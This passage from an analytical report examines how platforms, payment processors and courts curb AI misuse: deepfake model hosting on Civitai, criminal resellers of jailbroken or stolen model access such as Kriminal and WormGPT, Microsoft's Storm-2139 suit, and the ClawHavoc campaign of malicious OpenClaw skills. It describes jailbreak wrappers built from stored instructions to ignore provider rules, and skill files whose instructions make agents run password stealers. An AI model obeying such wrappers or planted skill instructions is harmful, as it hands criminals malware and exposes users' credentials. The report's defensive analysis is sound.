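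Uploads of these models were also more concentrated among a few users than requests were. Of the 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 had uploaded only one model each, together supplying 4% of the models, while a single user supplied 975. Women were again the main targets. In a separate sample of 2,083 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

The August 2024 ban on requests did not cover these unpaid uploads. A more capable open image model came out the same month, and by December users were adding almost 2,400 models of real people a month, the most in the study. Civitai's policy prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but Hawkins and colleagues note that it applied to the displayed images. An add-on without mature or suggestive sample images did not strictly break the rule, however its maker expected people to use it.

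Civitai could enforce a rule it cared about. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic images of minors.

Civitai could have refused a paid request before anyone did the work, which a site that only hosts files cannot do, because the requester had to describe the job in words that other users could understand. Some requesters would have disguised what they wanted, and entrants can submit explicit work that nobody asked for. But GPT-4.1 and one human reviewer found 323 requests involving real people from the public listings alone, so Civitai, which employed moderators, could have found them too.

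### The payment companies step in

Outside pressure led to Civitai's largest rule changes. According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all not-safe-for-work material or lose the ability to take payments.

Civitai first tried smaller concessions, tightening its content rules on 23 April (Wang, Xu and Lin, *Monet*, 2026). 404 Media reported that the company was banning several kinds of sexual content and depictions of self-harm (*Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Civitai also stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

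This did not satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or start a membership by card. In an update two days later, it said that the processor had "pulled out a day early, without warning".

Civitai banned all content depicting real people that same day, 22 May. The ban covered public figures and private individuals, explicit and non-explicit images, and even fan art of a film character if it showed the actor's face. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) cited the Take It Down Act, a new United States law on intimate images, and the European Union's AI Act. It also called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The payment companies required Civitai to complete it within the week.

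Civitai had promised that card payments would be back in June, but they returned in October, and only on a separate safe-for-work site with its own version of Buzz. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Users could no longer use Buzz for explicit images if they had earned it free through activity, a restriction that Civitai said would also deter people from using free credit to test its safety systems.

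Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, was the second private company to change the rules that summer. It prohibited sexually explicit uses from 31 July 2025, and Civitai withdrew the company's core models from its image generator, as it announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

### What Civitai does now

Civitai now has one site for general content and another for mature content. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* dates the split to April 2026 and says the mature site accepts only cryptocurrency. Sogni is a competitor trying to attract Civitai's users, so its account needs some caution. However, Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Civitai's change log, confirms that there are two sites.

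Since early November 2026, a model's owner has been able to give it a different title, description and cover picture on each site. Civitai checks the general site's version for mature content, but both versions lead to the same files. A respectable listing therefore does not show what an add-on can make, which is close to the gap that Hawkins and colleagues described.

Likeness detection is now one of several checks on Civitai. The company says it also scans text, classifies images, looks for celebrities and works with Thorn, a child protection organisation, to detect abuse material. Users help moderate through a voting game. At the game's lowest paid rank, a correct vote earns 100 gold and 400 gold is worth one Buzz, so a volunteer has to cast 4,000 correct votes to earn the amount of Buzz that Civitai sells for a dollar.

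Civitai still allows paid requests. On 20 November 2026 it added a service through which users can hire an approved creator directly. Civitai holds the customer's Buzz until the customer accepts the work, then waits 48 hours before paying the creator. It currently charges no fee for the service. Civitai could inspect the work while it holds the payment.

### Refusing payment as a form of regulation

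The payment companies got results quickly. Some requests for real people stayed on Civitai after it banned such requests, but when a payment processor gave it a deadline, Civitai set out to remove every model of a real person within days. A threat to cut off payments puts all of a platform's income at risk, including what it earns from harmless users. PromptBase bans sexual prompts for the same reason.

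Outsiders cannot see how the payment companies decide. Civitai did not name the processors, so nobody can compare its account with theirs. If Civitai's account is right, the processors wanted it to remove all explicit material, including drawings of imaginary adults. Civitai removed models of real people, which had by far the clearest victims, but this did not restore card payments.

Other platforms have had similar trouble with payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, restricted both pornography and depictions of celebrities in July 2025. Fansly, where people sell adult content to subscribers, effectively banned furries (fans of human-like animal characters). 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that the company blamed processors for treating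 some furry art as simulated bestiality. WishTender, a wish-list site for creators, lost its Stripe account because of what it called "an unexpected policy change". 404 Media had to compare old versions of Stripe's terms to find a likely explanation, a new ban on "fetish services".

Enforcement by payment companies can also miss the people doing harm. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult industry group, objected to Stripe handling sales for AI platforms that made sexual images of real people without their consent. He told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in a survey had reported being banned by Stripe. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* argues against the processors' power over culture, but accepts that people were using models on Civitai to cause harm.

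If Civitai removes a model, its owner can now appeal through a form on the site. Civitai described no such procedure for its own dispute with payment companies. It spent nine months approaching one processor after another, then decided to build a system that didn't depend on them.

That decision also shows how a payment company can lose its influence. Once a platform has moved its explicit content to a site that takes only cryptocurrency, card companies have no service left to withdraw from that site. Civitai has said it wants to let anyone run their own version of its site, so that neither a payment processor nor a government can shut it down. In its October 2025 announcement, Civitai presented this as a defence of creative freedom, but independent versions would also make a ban on models of real people much harder to enforce.

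Payment refusal therefore works best as a last resort for enforcing a narrow rule, such as a ban on sexual images of real people without consent. Processors could publish that rule, give a platform written reasons and time to comply, and let it appeal to someone who did not make the decision. They would keep most of their power to stop serious abuse, and lawful artists would have less to fear from a change in terms of service.

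### Where the removed models went

Civitai left the banned models available to their uploaders for a short time before deleting them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users took advantage of this warning, working together to save the files and uploading more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Yet *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests. Creators who spend months on an add-on have a fair claim to get their files back, but Civitai could have taken the public pages down first and returned the files privately. Uploaders could still have shared the files again, but it would have been harder to assemble a collective archive from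 other people's work.

The 5,000 files equal about 15% of the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai five months before the ban. The comparison is rough, since users kept uploading until May and may have saved copies elsewhere, but it suggests that most of those models did not reappear in that archive.

Wang and colleagues (2026) searched eight model hubs for image models that openly advertised a harmful use and found 23,947 as of May 2026. They counted a use as harmful if at least one of seven hubs prohibited or restricted it, which is a very broad definition. About 76% of the models involved sex or nudity, 38% infringed intellectual property, and some did both. Only 935, or 4%, were for the likeness of real people. The study's classifier linked 1,105 models to minors in sexual contexts. In a check of 500 models, the classifier agreed with human experts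 90% of the time.

Those 935 models are far fewer than the 34,439 on Civitai alone at the end of 2024. The bans probably explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under one tag, while Wang and colleagues searched by keyword, which misses models whose makers conceal their purpose.

The study found that 40.76% of the models were mirrored, meaning that one hub had copied or linked to a listing on another. The researchers counted copies separately, so this is the share of listings that were copies, not the share of originals that had been copied. An archive site with no published content policy accounted for 8,318 of the 9,760 copies, because everything on it came from elsewhere. On the other seven hubs, copies made up 9% of the listings.

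Many of that archive's listings date from 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The archive also kept 997 models available that Civitai had already removed, or 12% of its collection. Meanwhile, the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. For content in this broad sense, the April rules seem to have prompted a lot of copying without much reducing new uploads.

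Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument, sometimes made for leaving such models up, that removal is pointless once copies exist. They say that extra effort still deters people. Part of their evidence is that users made only 186 explicit models from a version of Stable Diffusion whose training data excluded adult images, compared with 37,075 from the version before it. This shows that people avoid inconvenience, but many may have kept using the earlier version, which was still available. Removal from a popular site, like Reddit's ban, is likely to deter curious visitors more than determined ones.

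Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share identifiers or hashes of models that break their rules, keep track of copies, and tell each other when they remove something. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, so a hub can recognise a removed model at upload without running it or looking at any pictures.

The archive's structure makes hash matching more promising. The archive keeps many of its copies on Hugging Face, where the researchers traced 3,820 files to just 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the storage pages had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems, and visitors have little reason to report a page when they can't tell what is on it. Hash matching doesn't need a description, but it would fail if someone altered a file or trained a new one from the same photographs,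 so it would mainly catch people who copy in bulk.

Civitai already checks for copied files to protect its creators. Since October 2026 it has refused to publish a model file that is already live on another creator's page, and it withholds the reward for a paid request if the winning file belongs to someone else. It could use the same kind of check to block files that it or another hub has removed for depicting a real person.

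A shared list would need rules about who can add to it. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had filled the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, hoping that stricter platforms would automatically delete unauthorised copies. Developers like these could use a shared list to remove a rival's work from every participating platform at once.

Each entry should also state why the first hub removed the file. Other hubs could then block a model made from a private person's photographs, but decide for themselves whether to host a nude drawing that one site had deleted to keep accepting card payments. If entries gave no reasons, one payment company's demand could lead hubs that had never dealt with it to remove the same file.

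## Sellers of unrestricted AI access and Microsoft's lawsuit

Card companies could pressure Civitai because it wanted to take card payments. People who sell unrestricted access to AI models often take cryptocurrency and advertise on criminal forums, so many have no card account to lose. But very few own the model they sell. They rent, steal or download it, and usually rent the website they sell it through, which gives other companies several chances to stop them.

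### Where the sellers get their models

Some sellers resell an ordinary commercial model under their own name. They open a paid account with the model's provider and add stored instructions for the model to ignore the provider's rules.

Other sellers offer access to stolen accounts, or to accounts they opened to collect free credit. The buyer gets a mainstream model at a steep discount, and if the provider notices misuse, it bans an account that isn't in the buyer's name. Still others sell access to an open model that they run on rented computers.

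The security company Rapid7 concluded that most criminal AI services in early 2026 relied on jailbreaks, wrappers or modified open models, and that few used new models built by criminals. All of these services need help from legitimate businesses.

| What the seller offers | Source of the model | Other services needed | Who sees the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrapped commercial model | A paid account with a provider | Web hosting, payment, sometimes web search | The seller and the provider |
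| Stolen or fraudulent accounts | Other people's accounts, or free credit | A shop or messaging channel, payment | The provider, and the seller if it relays them |
| An open model | A free download | Rented computers, web hosting, payment | Usually only the seller |

### The first sellers, in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the main historical study of this trade. The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to October 2023. Of the 13,353 listings they found, only 25 were for AI services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Those 25 advertised 14 different services.

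Prices ranged from about $5 to $199, and most were for monthly subscriptions. Lin and colleagues compare these prices with the $399 charged for a computer worm, but the worm was finished malware, while a chatbot subscription only lets the buyer ask for malware.

They also traced payments to one seller, WormGPT, through its cryptocurrency addresses. It received 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, which they valued at $28,325. Either this total or the coin amounts they list must be wrong. They valued 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, when the price that summer was roughly $25,000 to $30,000. At the prices of the time, the bitcoin and ether they list would have been worth about $10,000 to $12,000.

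The researchers obtained nine of the services, buying seven and getting two as free samples. They also paid the sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing. WormGPT's income may therefore reflect its advertising more than its usefulness to criminals.

The sellers used ordinary web services. WormGPT, FraudGPT and XXXGPT took payments through Sellix, an online shop service, or BTCPay Server, software for accepting cryptocurrency. BLACKHATGPT's shop ran on Netlify, a web host. BadGPT used Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between a website and its visitors. The WormGPT, XXXGPT and BLACKHATGPT shops were still open in June 2024, although WormGPT's seller had announced that the project was closing.

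On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired two old models in a routine change, and three of the nine services the researchers had obtained stopped working. OpenAI did not have to identify the sellers to cut off their access to the models. Nothing else the researchers recorded stopped as many of the services, though two more disappeared when their websites shut down.

Free chatbots were far more numerous than paid services. Lin and colleagues searched for them on FlowGPT and on Poe, a site owned by Quora where people build and share custom chatbots. Entering 73 keywords into the sites' search functions, they found 198 chatbots that produced malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages when tested. The test was lenient, since a chatbot needed only one usable answer in three attempts. The chatbots belonged to 109 accounts on Poe and 54 on FlowGPT, and most accounts had only one.

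The researchers reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. Poe asked for the chatbots' names, while FlowGPT did not reply. By March 2024, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available. A free demonstration of XXXGPT stayed on Poe throughout the researchers' monitoring, from July 2023 to March 2024. Difficulty finding the chatbots was clearly not what prevented their removal, since outsiders had found them with a search box.

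### What sellers charged in 2026

SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes Kriminal, a chatbot marketed openly to cybercriminals, which appeared in Google's search results and had a public price page. The original research is *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* by ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes. Kriminal's paid plans ran from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, and single messages cost 10 cents.

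The site claimed 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages sent, or eight messages per user. At 10 cents each, those messages would have brought in $1,840. Kriminal's operators control the counter, so even that small sum may be inflated.

ThreatDown found the names of Kriminal's suppliers in the website's public code. Google Cloud hosted the site, behind Cloudflare. xAI's Grok answered most requests, and OpenRouter passed some of the others to open models. Tavily supplied web search, and NowPayments processed cryptocurrency payments. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, but SecureWorld notes that the evidence that Kriminal used Claude is weaker. The chatbot named Grok when the researchers asked what it was running on, and nothing similar confirmed the use of Claude.

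The suppliers of such a business bear more responsibility than ThreatDown suggests. ThreatDown argues that the business is hard to remove because each supplier sees only its own part, but anyone at Cloudflare or NowPayments could have read the public page that advertised the service. xAI received every request sent to Grok, each with the same stored instructions attached, and could have closed the account without knowing who hosted the site or how customers paid.

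According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), Grok's terms forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its output, but it was not publicly known whether anyone had acted against the accounts behind Kriminal. If xAI had cut them off, the operators could have moved to another model, but they would have had to find a new supplier each time their current one noticed them.

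Luciferus appears to use an open model instead. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos, another security company, found the service advertised on a criminal forum in August 2026. The seller claimed to have built an original model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba.

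The forum advertisement offered three levels at $35, $55 and $75 a month. Luciferus's own website listed three levels under different names, at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. The forum price was 58% or 59% higher at each level, so these were probably the same products with a uniform markup, or one of the lists was out of date.

The steepest discounts are on other people's accounts. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, discussed this trade with the *Financial Times* in September 2026. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese article about the *Financial Times* report, states that Google's researchers found sellers offering access to Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models for up to 97% off, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6.

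Google followed this in November with *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), a report on thefts that its security business, Mandiant, had investigated. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that some criminals now specialise in breaking into accounts, while others combine the stolen access and resell it. One such service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use and left a single victim with a bill of almost $1 million, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).

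Google advises companies to set spending caps, among other precautions. A $5,000 cap would prevent a $1 million bill. But in several of the cases, the victim had never switched on the AI services that the thieves used, and a company is unlikely to cap a service it doesn't know it has. Google and other cloud companies could set a low cap by default and ask for new confirmation before anyone raises it.

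Some cheap access comes from promotions. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller that told customers it pooled accounts holding free credit from cloud companies, then charged them 5% to 15% of the official price. The operators accidentally exposed their user count, which was 881. Okta, which sells login systems, notes that many buyers are in China, where the leading American models are not officially available. These buyers may have no harmful purpose.

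### Paying for a model that is free

Buyers of these services have little way of knowing what they contain. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of a service sold as an unrestricted AI for hackers. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), more than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. The service ran an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with stored instructions to act like an AI without limits. The model summarised public articles about cybersecurity. The advertised tools for scanning networks and producing viruses that change their own code did not exist.

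Price is a poor indicator of what these services can do. Comparable services in that market cost between $60 and $700, while Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a free program with functions similar to WormGPT's. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose labels described them as uncensored or something similar, so the 200 paying customers could have downloaded an open model for free.

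In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how a market can be ruined when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the services on a forum are worth $100 a month to a buyer and the other half are worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay at most $50 a month. If a working service costs $60 a month to run, its seller will leave, and only the worthless ones will remain.

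The trade in AI access has not collapsed like this, probably because buyers can check some things themselves. They see immediately whether a chatbot refuses a request, and within a few weeks whether an account stays open. Buyers have a much harder time telling which model is answering or whether its advice is any good, particularly the unskilled buyers these services are supposed to help. Sophos, for instance, asked Luciferus for malware and received code, but did not test it.

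Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured how often resellers supply the wrong model. They identified 17 services used in 187 academic papers, then tested three of the services on eight well-known models each. When they compared the answers with those of known models, 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model only loosely.

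In a trial with known answers, the method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone cannot explain the 11 failures. Fraud may not explain all of them either. In six cases, the closest match was a cheaper or weaker model, which would save the seller money. But in four, it was a newer or larger model from the same company, which looks more like careless administration or a limit of the test than fraud.

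A reseller's model could pass the identity test and still perform poorly. On questions from a medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when the researchers used it directly, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The test had matched all three to that model, one of them loosely. Trained researchers with a laboratory had trouble judging what a reseller supplies, so a criminal with a $13 subscription has little chance of doing so.

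Buyers also have few ways to get their money back. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Reviews, guarantees and escrow

Platforms normally protect buyers from sellers who don't deliver by offering reviews, guarantees or escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the goods. In a market for unrestricted AI access, the same services would help criminals find reliable sellers.

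Reviews were a poor guide to the services in the 2023 study. Lin and colleagues found no scam reports on the listings' own pages, although forum members had complained about four of the services in other discussions. Four other services received consistently good reviews, but three of them stopped working when OpenAI retired its old models.

Guarantees are more useful because they address the buyer's main risk, which is that the provider will ban the account. Hultquist described sellers who promise a free replacement login if this happens. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* quotes an advertisement offering a month's shared use of a ChatGPT Plus account for $6.99, with a one-month warranty.

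Bans can still hurt a seller who offers a guarantee, because the guarantee moves the cost of a ban from the buyer to the seller. Suppose a seller charges $20 a month and pays $4 for each stolen login. The seller makes $16 with no bans, $12 with one ban, and nothing with four. Providers can therefore make the business unprofitable if they close accounts quickly enough.

Escrow would have protected the researchers from the three sellers who took their money and sent nothing. It works best for something simple, such as a login that either works or doesn't. It no longer protects a buyer who accepts a subscription and releases the money after a day's use, even if the account fails in the third week or the advice turns out to be wrong.

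Criminal forums also protect buyers by banning sellers who cheat them. Okta describes a seller of AI accounts who had a history of defrauding customers and had been banned from BreachForums, a well-known criminal forum. Such bans make the remaining sellers more trustworthy, which helps the forum but harms the public.

A lawful platform should therefore be careful about what it adds to a suspicious listing, because newcomers can take a high usage count as a recommendation. On FlowGPT, the malicious chatbots averaged 10,603 uses each, against 3,846 for a hand-picked sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. If Poe or a prompt shop is investigating a chatbot that seems to offer malicious code, it can hide the chatbot's ratings and usage figures and stop recommending it at once, even if deciding whether to remove it takes another week.

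Security researchers have a related problem when they publish test results. Exposing a service as a fraud, as Positive Technologies did, discourages customers, but confirming that a named service works could attract them. Researchers might do better to give details of working services to the AI provider or the police. Zhang and colleagues also report that independent sites have begun to test resellers for substituted models, which helps honest buyers but can also help criminals.

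Fraud among sellers is not dependable protection, though, because disappointed buyers can turn to open models. Bitsight, a security company, followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT fell 8.7%, while mentions of open models rose sharply. These figures measure what forum members talk about, which may differ from what they use.

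### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in Virginia in December 2024 to stop a group of resellers it calls Storm-2139. The case became public in January 2025, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme*. Microsoft alleges that members used customers' stolen credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models, and that the group produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

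Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price, and users made the images. These roles resemble those of author, shop and buyer on a prompt marketplace.

In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of them, a resident of Illinois, for the same reason, but kept the right to refile them.

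Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) makes six kinds of claim:

- **Computer Fraud and Abuse Act:** the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers.
- **Digital Millennium Copyright Act:** here, the section against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works.
- **Lanham Act:** federal trademark law.
- **Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act:** a law against organised patterns of crime, which also allows civil suits.
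- **Trespass to chattels:** a state-law claim for interfering with someone's movable property.
- **Tortious interference:** a state-law claim for disrupting someone's contracts.

All six claims concern Microsoft's own computers, software, brands and contracts. The celebrities in the images are not plaintiffs, and Microsoft would not need to prove that any picture harmed them. It sued three users for allegedly gaining unauthorized access to its service, even though it said they did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules.

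Most of the defendants seemed to live abroad, so Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia could hear the case. It pointed out that the group had rented an Amazon server in the state and used web addresses ending in .org and .net, which are managed by organisations based in Reston, Virginia. As a fallback, it cited the group's use of American companies such as Cloudflare.

The court quickly issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Members began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' personal details and photographs. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and other countries. At the end of February 2025, Microsoft was still amending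 its complaint, and the court had not decided whether any defendant was liable.

### What a lawsuit can reach

A platform's rules apply only to its own site. Poe can delete a chatbot and ban its owner, but the owner can then open an account elsewhere. In its complaint, Microsoft links the defendants to a text-sharing page, public code repositories and several other websites, which no single site's moderators could have dealt with. A lawsuit targets the people behind the accounts. It also gives a company legal tools for identifying them, such as discovery, the court process for obtaining evidence from others. Microsoft says it identified defendants through "investigation and discovery".

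A court order can also let a company in Microsoft's position take control of a web address even when the supplier will not act on a complaint. Okta reported the reseller with 881 users to Cloudflare, which put a phishing warning in front of the reseller's main website. But as of 16 July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act on a second address connected to the same service, so Okta could only publish its findings and keep reporting.

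Lawsuits are slower and much more expensive than moderation, and a judgment may be hard to enforce against someone in Iran or Vietnam. Microsoft says its case strongly deterred the group's members. If so, the deterrent effect did not extend to the whole trade, because Hultquist reported a marked increase in this kind of theft in 2026. The increase might have been larger without the lawsuit, but nobody has the evidence to tell.

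The strength of a model company's legal case also depends on how the seller gets access to the model. Microsoft's strongest facts are the stolen credentials, which make its case resemble an ordinary computer break-in. xAI would have a less straightforward case against Kriminal's operators if they opened and paid for their own account instead of stealing a login. It could sue them for breaking its terms, and perhaps for bypassing its safeguards. Alibaba and Mistral would have even less of a case, because they published their models for anyone to download, and a seller can run one on rented computers without using the companies' own. The companies best placed to act against those sellers are the ones that rent them computers, host their websites and process their payments.

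## Screening agent skills on ClawHub

On ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, criminals have mostly attacked the people who install the skills. Unlike jailbreak buyers, who know what they are buying and want it to work, these users are deceived. For example, someone looking for a weather tool can install a malicious skill that steals their passwords.

### How written instructions came to act like software

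A skill's instructions are in a file named SKILL.md. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for handling PDF files. A short header contains the skill's name and a description, which says to use the skill when the user mentions PDFs. The body tells the agent to extract the text by running a script from the same folder. The agent loads the full instructions only if the description suggests that the skill would be useful for the task (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*).

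According to VirusTotal (2026), OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands, change files and use the network. A sentence in SKILL.md telling the agent to send a file somewhere can therefore have the same effect as a line of code. Li, Wu and colleagues add that the skill format has no firm boundary between instructions and data, and that approving a skill once gives it lasting permissions.

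ChatGPT's original plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, were safer than skills because their code ran on the plugin maker's servers and OpenAI reviewed each one before listing it. Skills lack those protections, but anyone who can write clear instructions can make one.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It gained 60,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within four days of its final renaming in late January, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish skills on its registry, ClawHub. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes this requirement as the only restriction, and an attacker could meet it by opening accounts a week early.

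Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account.

Koi (2026), another security company, then audited all 2,857 skills on the site and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and ClawHub's own software under a misspelled name. Their professional-looking documentation included instructions to install an extra program first, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

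By 5 February, Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. On 16 February, Koi raised its count to 824. By then, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills.

The three totals measure different things. Koi's 341 malicious skills were on the site during its audit, so dividing them by 2,857 gives a share of 12%. Antiy counted packages in the registry's historical archive, including some that ClawHub had already removed, so dividing its 1,184 by the 3,498 skills left after the clean-up would give a meaningless 34%. Koi's 824 seems to be a running total, so the share of malicious skills on the site that day was probably below 7.7%.

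The coverage of the registry's public archive explains the gap between Antiy's figure of 1,184 and Koi's 824 better than ASTELD's account, which describes 1,184 as the total after the investigation widened. Antiy's figure is eleven days older than Koi's. In March, *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) collected 48,682 skills from the archive. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, estimate that the site had only 33,399 visible listings that month.

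Two of the 12 accounts Antiy identified published 1,067 of the malicious packages, or 90%. A limit on the number of skills per account would have worked much better here than against jailbreak sharing in 2023, which was far less concentrated. If ClawHub had allowed new accounts to publish only ten skills each, the attackers would have needed 107 accounts to publish what those two did.

### Faking popularity

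Li, Wu and colleagues report that the attackers also inflated their skills' downloads and ratings. Koi's audit doesn't mention this, but other researchers showed it was easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, told The Stack that he had pushed his own test skill past 4,000 downloads. The site did not limit requests or check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. OpenClaw later made him its lead security adviser.

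Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a second flaw, which let anyone push a skill to first place in the rankings. According to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*, Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March and OpenClaw fixed it in under 24 hours.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people an attack reached. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still available. They had 14,285 downloads in total, but some or most of those may have been fake.

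Even without manipulation, download counts are less informative than the votes on JailbreakChat, because users download a skill before finding out what it does, while JailbreakChat users could vote after trying a prompt. VPNCentral also reports Silverfort's warning that agents able to choose their own skills may, like people, treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

### What ClawHub changed

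ClawHub's operators removed most of the known malicious skills within days, and Steinberger added a way for users to report others. Each user could have up to 20 reports open at once, and the site automatically hid any skill that three people had reported. This allowed skills to be hidden quickly, but it also let any three people hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

In February, OpenClaw announced that every new skill would go through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs and uses a language model to summarise what a skill does. ClawHub approved skills rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. Authors who thought the scan was wrong could email the company. OpenClaw acknowledged that a harmful instruction in ordinary language would not match any virus signature.

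ClawHub also began rescanning active skills daily, because an author can change a skill after it passes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned existing skills and added password-stealing code later. One family of these clones reached 1.7 million downloads.

Since June, ClawHub has put each new skill through three scanners before listing it, according to OpenClaw. VirusTotal checks for malware, ClawHub's own software checks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, checks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. An OpenAI model then uses the results, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Each listing has a card that shows who published the skill and what the checks found.

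However, a publisher's name can mislead, as Underhill (2026) reported the same month in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*.

The earlier checks missed some obvious attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two, published on 17 May, asked users to complete the same kind of fake installation step as the ClawHavoc skills, and one of these had a "Pass" verdict. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Five is few for a registry of this size, but ClawHub should have been able to catch copies of ClawHavoc, the best-known attack on the registry.

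Other registries have had similar failures. In November 2026, a malicious copy of a popular skill was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans, as Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

Xiong and Zhang's September 2026 study found that the number of listings to review rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days, a net increase of about 350 a day. User feedback offered little help, since 77.86% of the skills had neither stars nor comments. Of the skills the researchers could read, 85% contained signs of sensitive access, such as running commands or using the network. Many useful skills need that access, so these signs alone justify reviewing a skill but not removing it.

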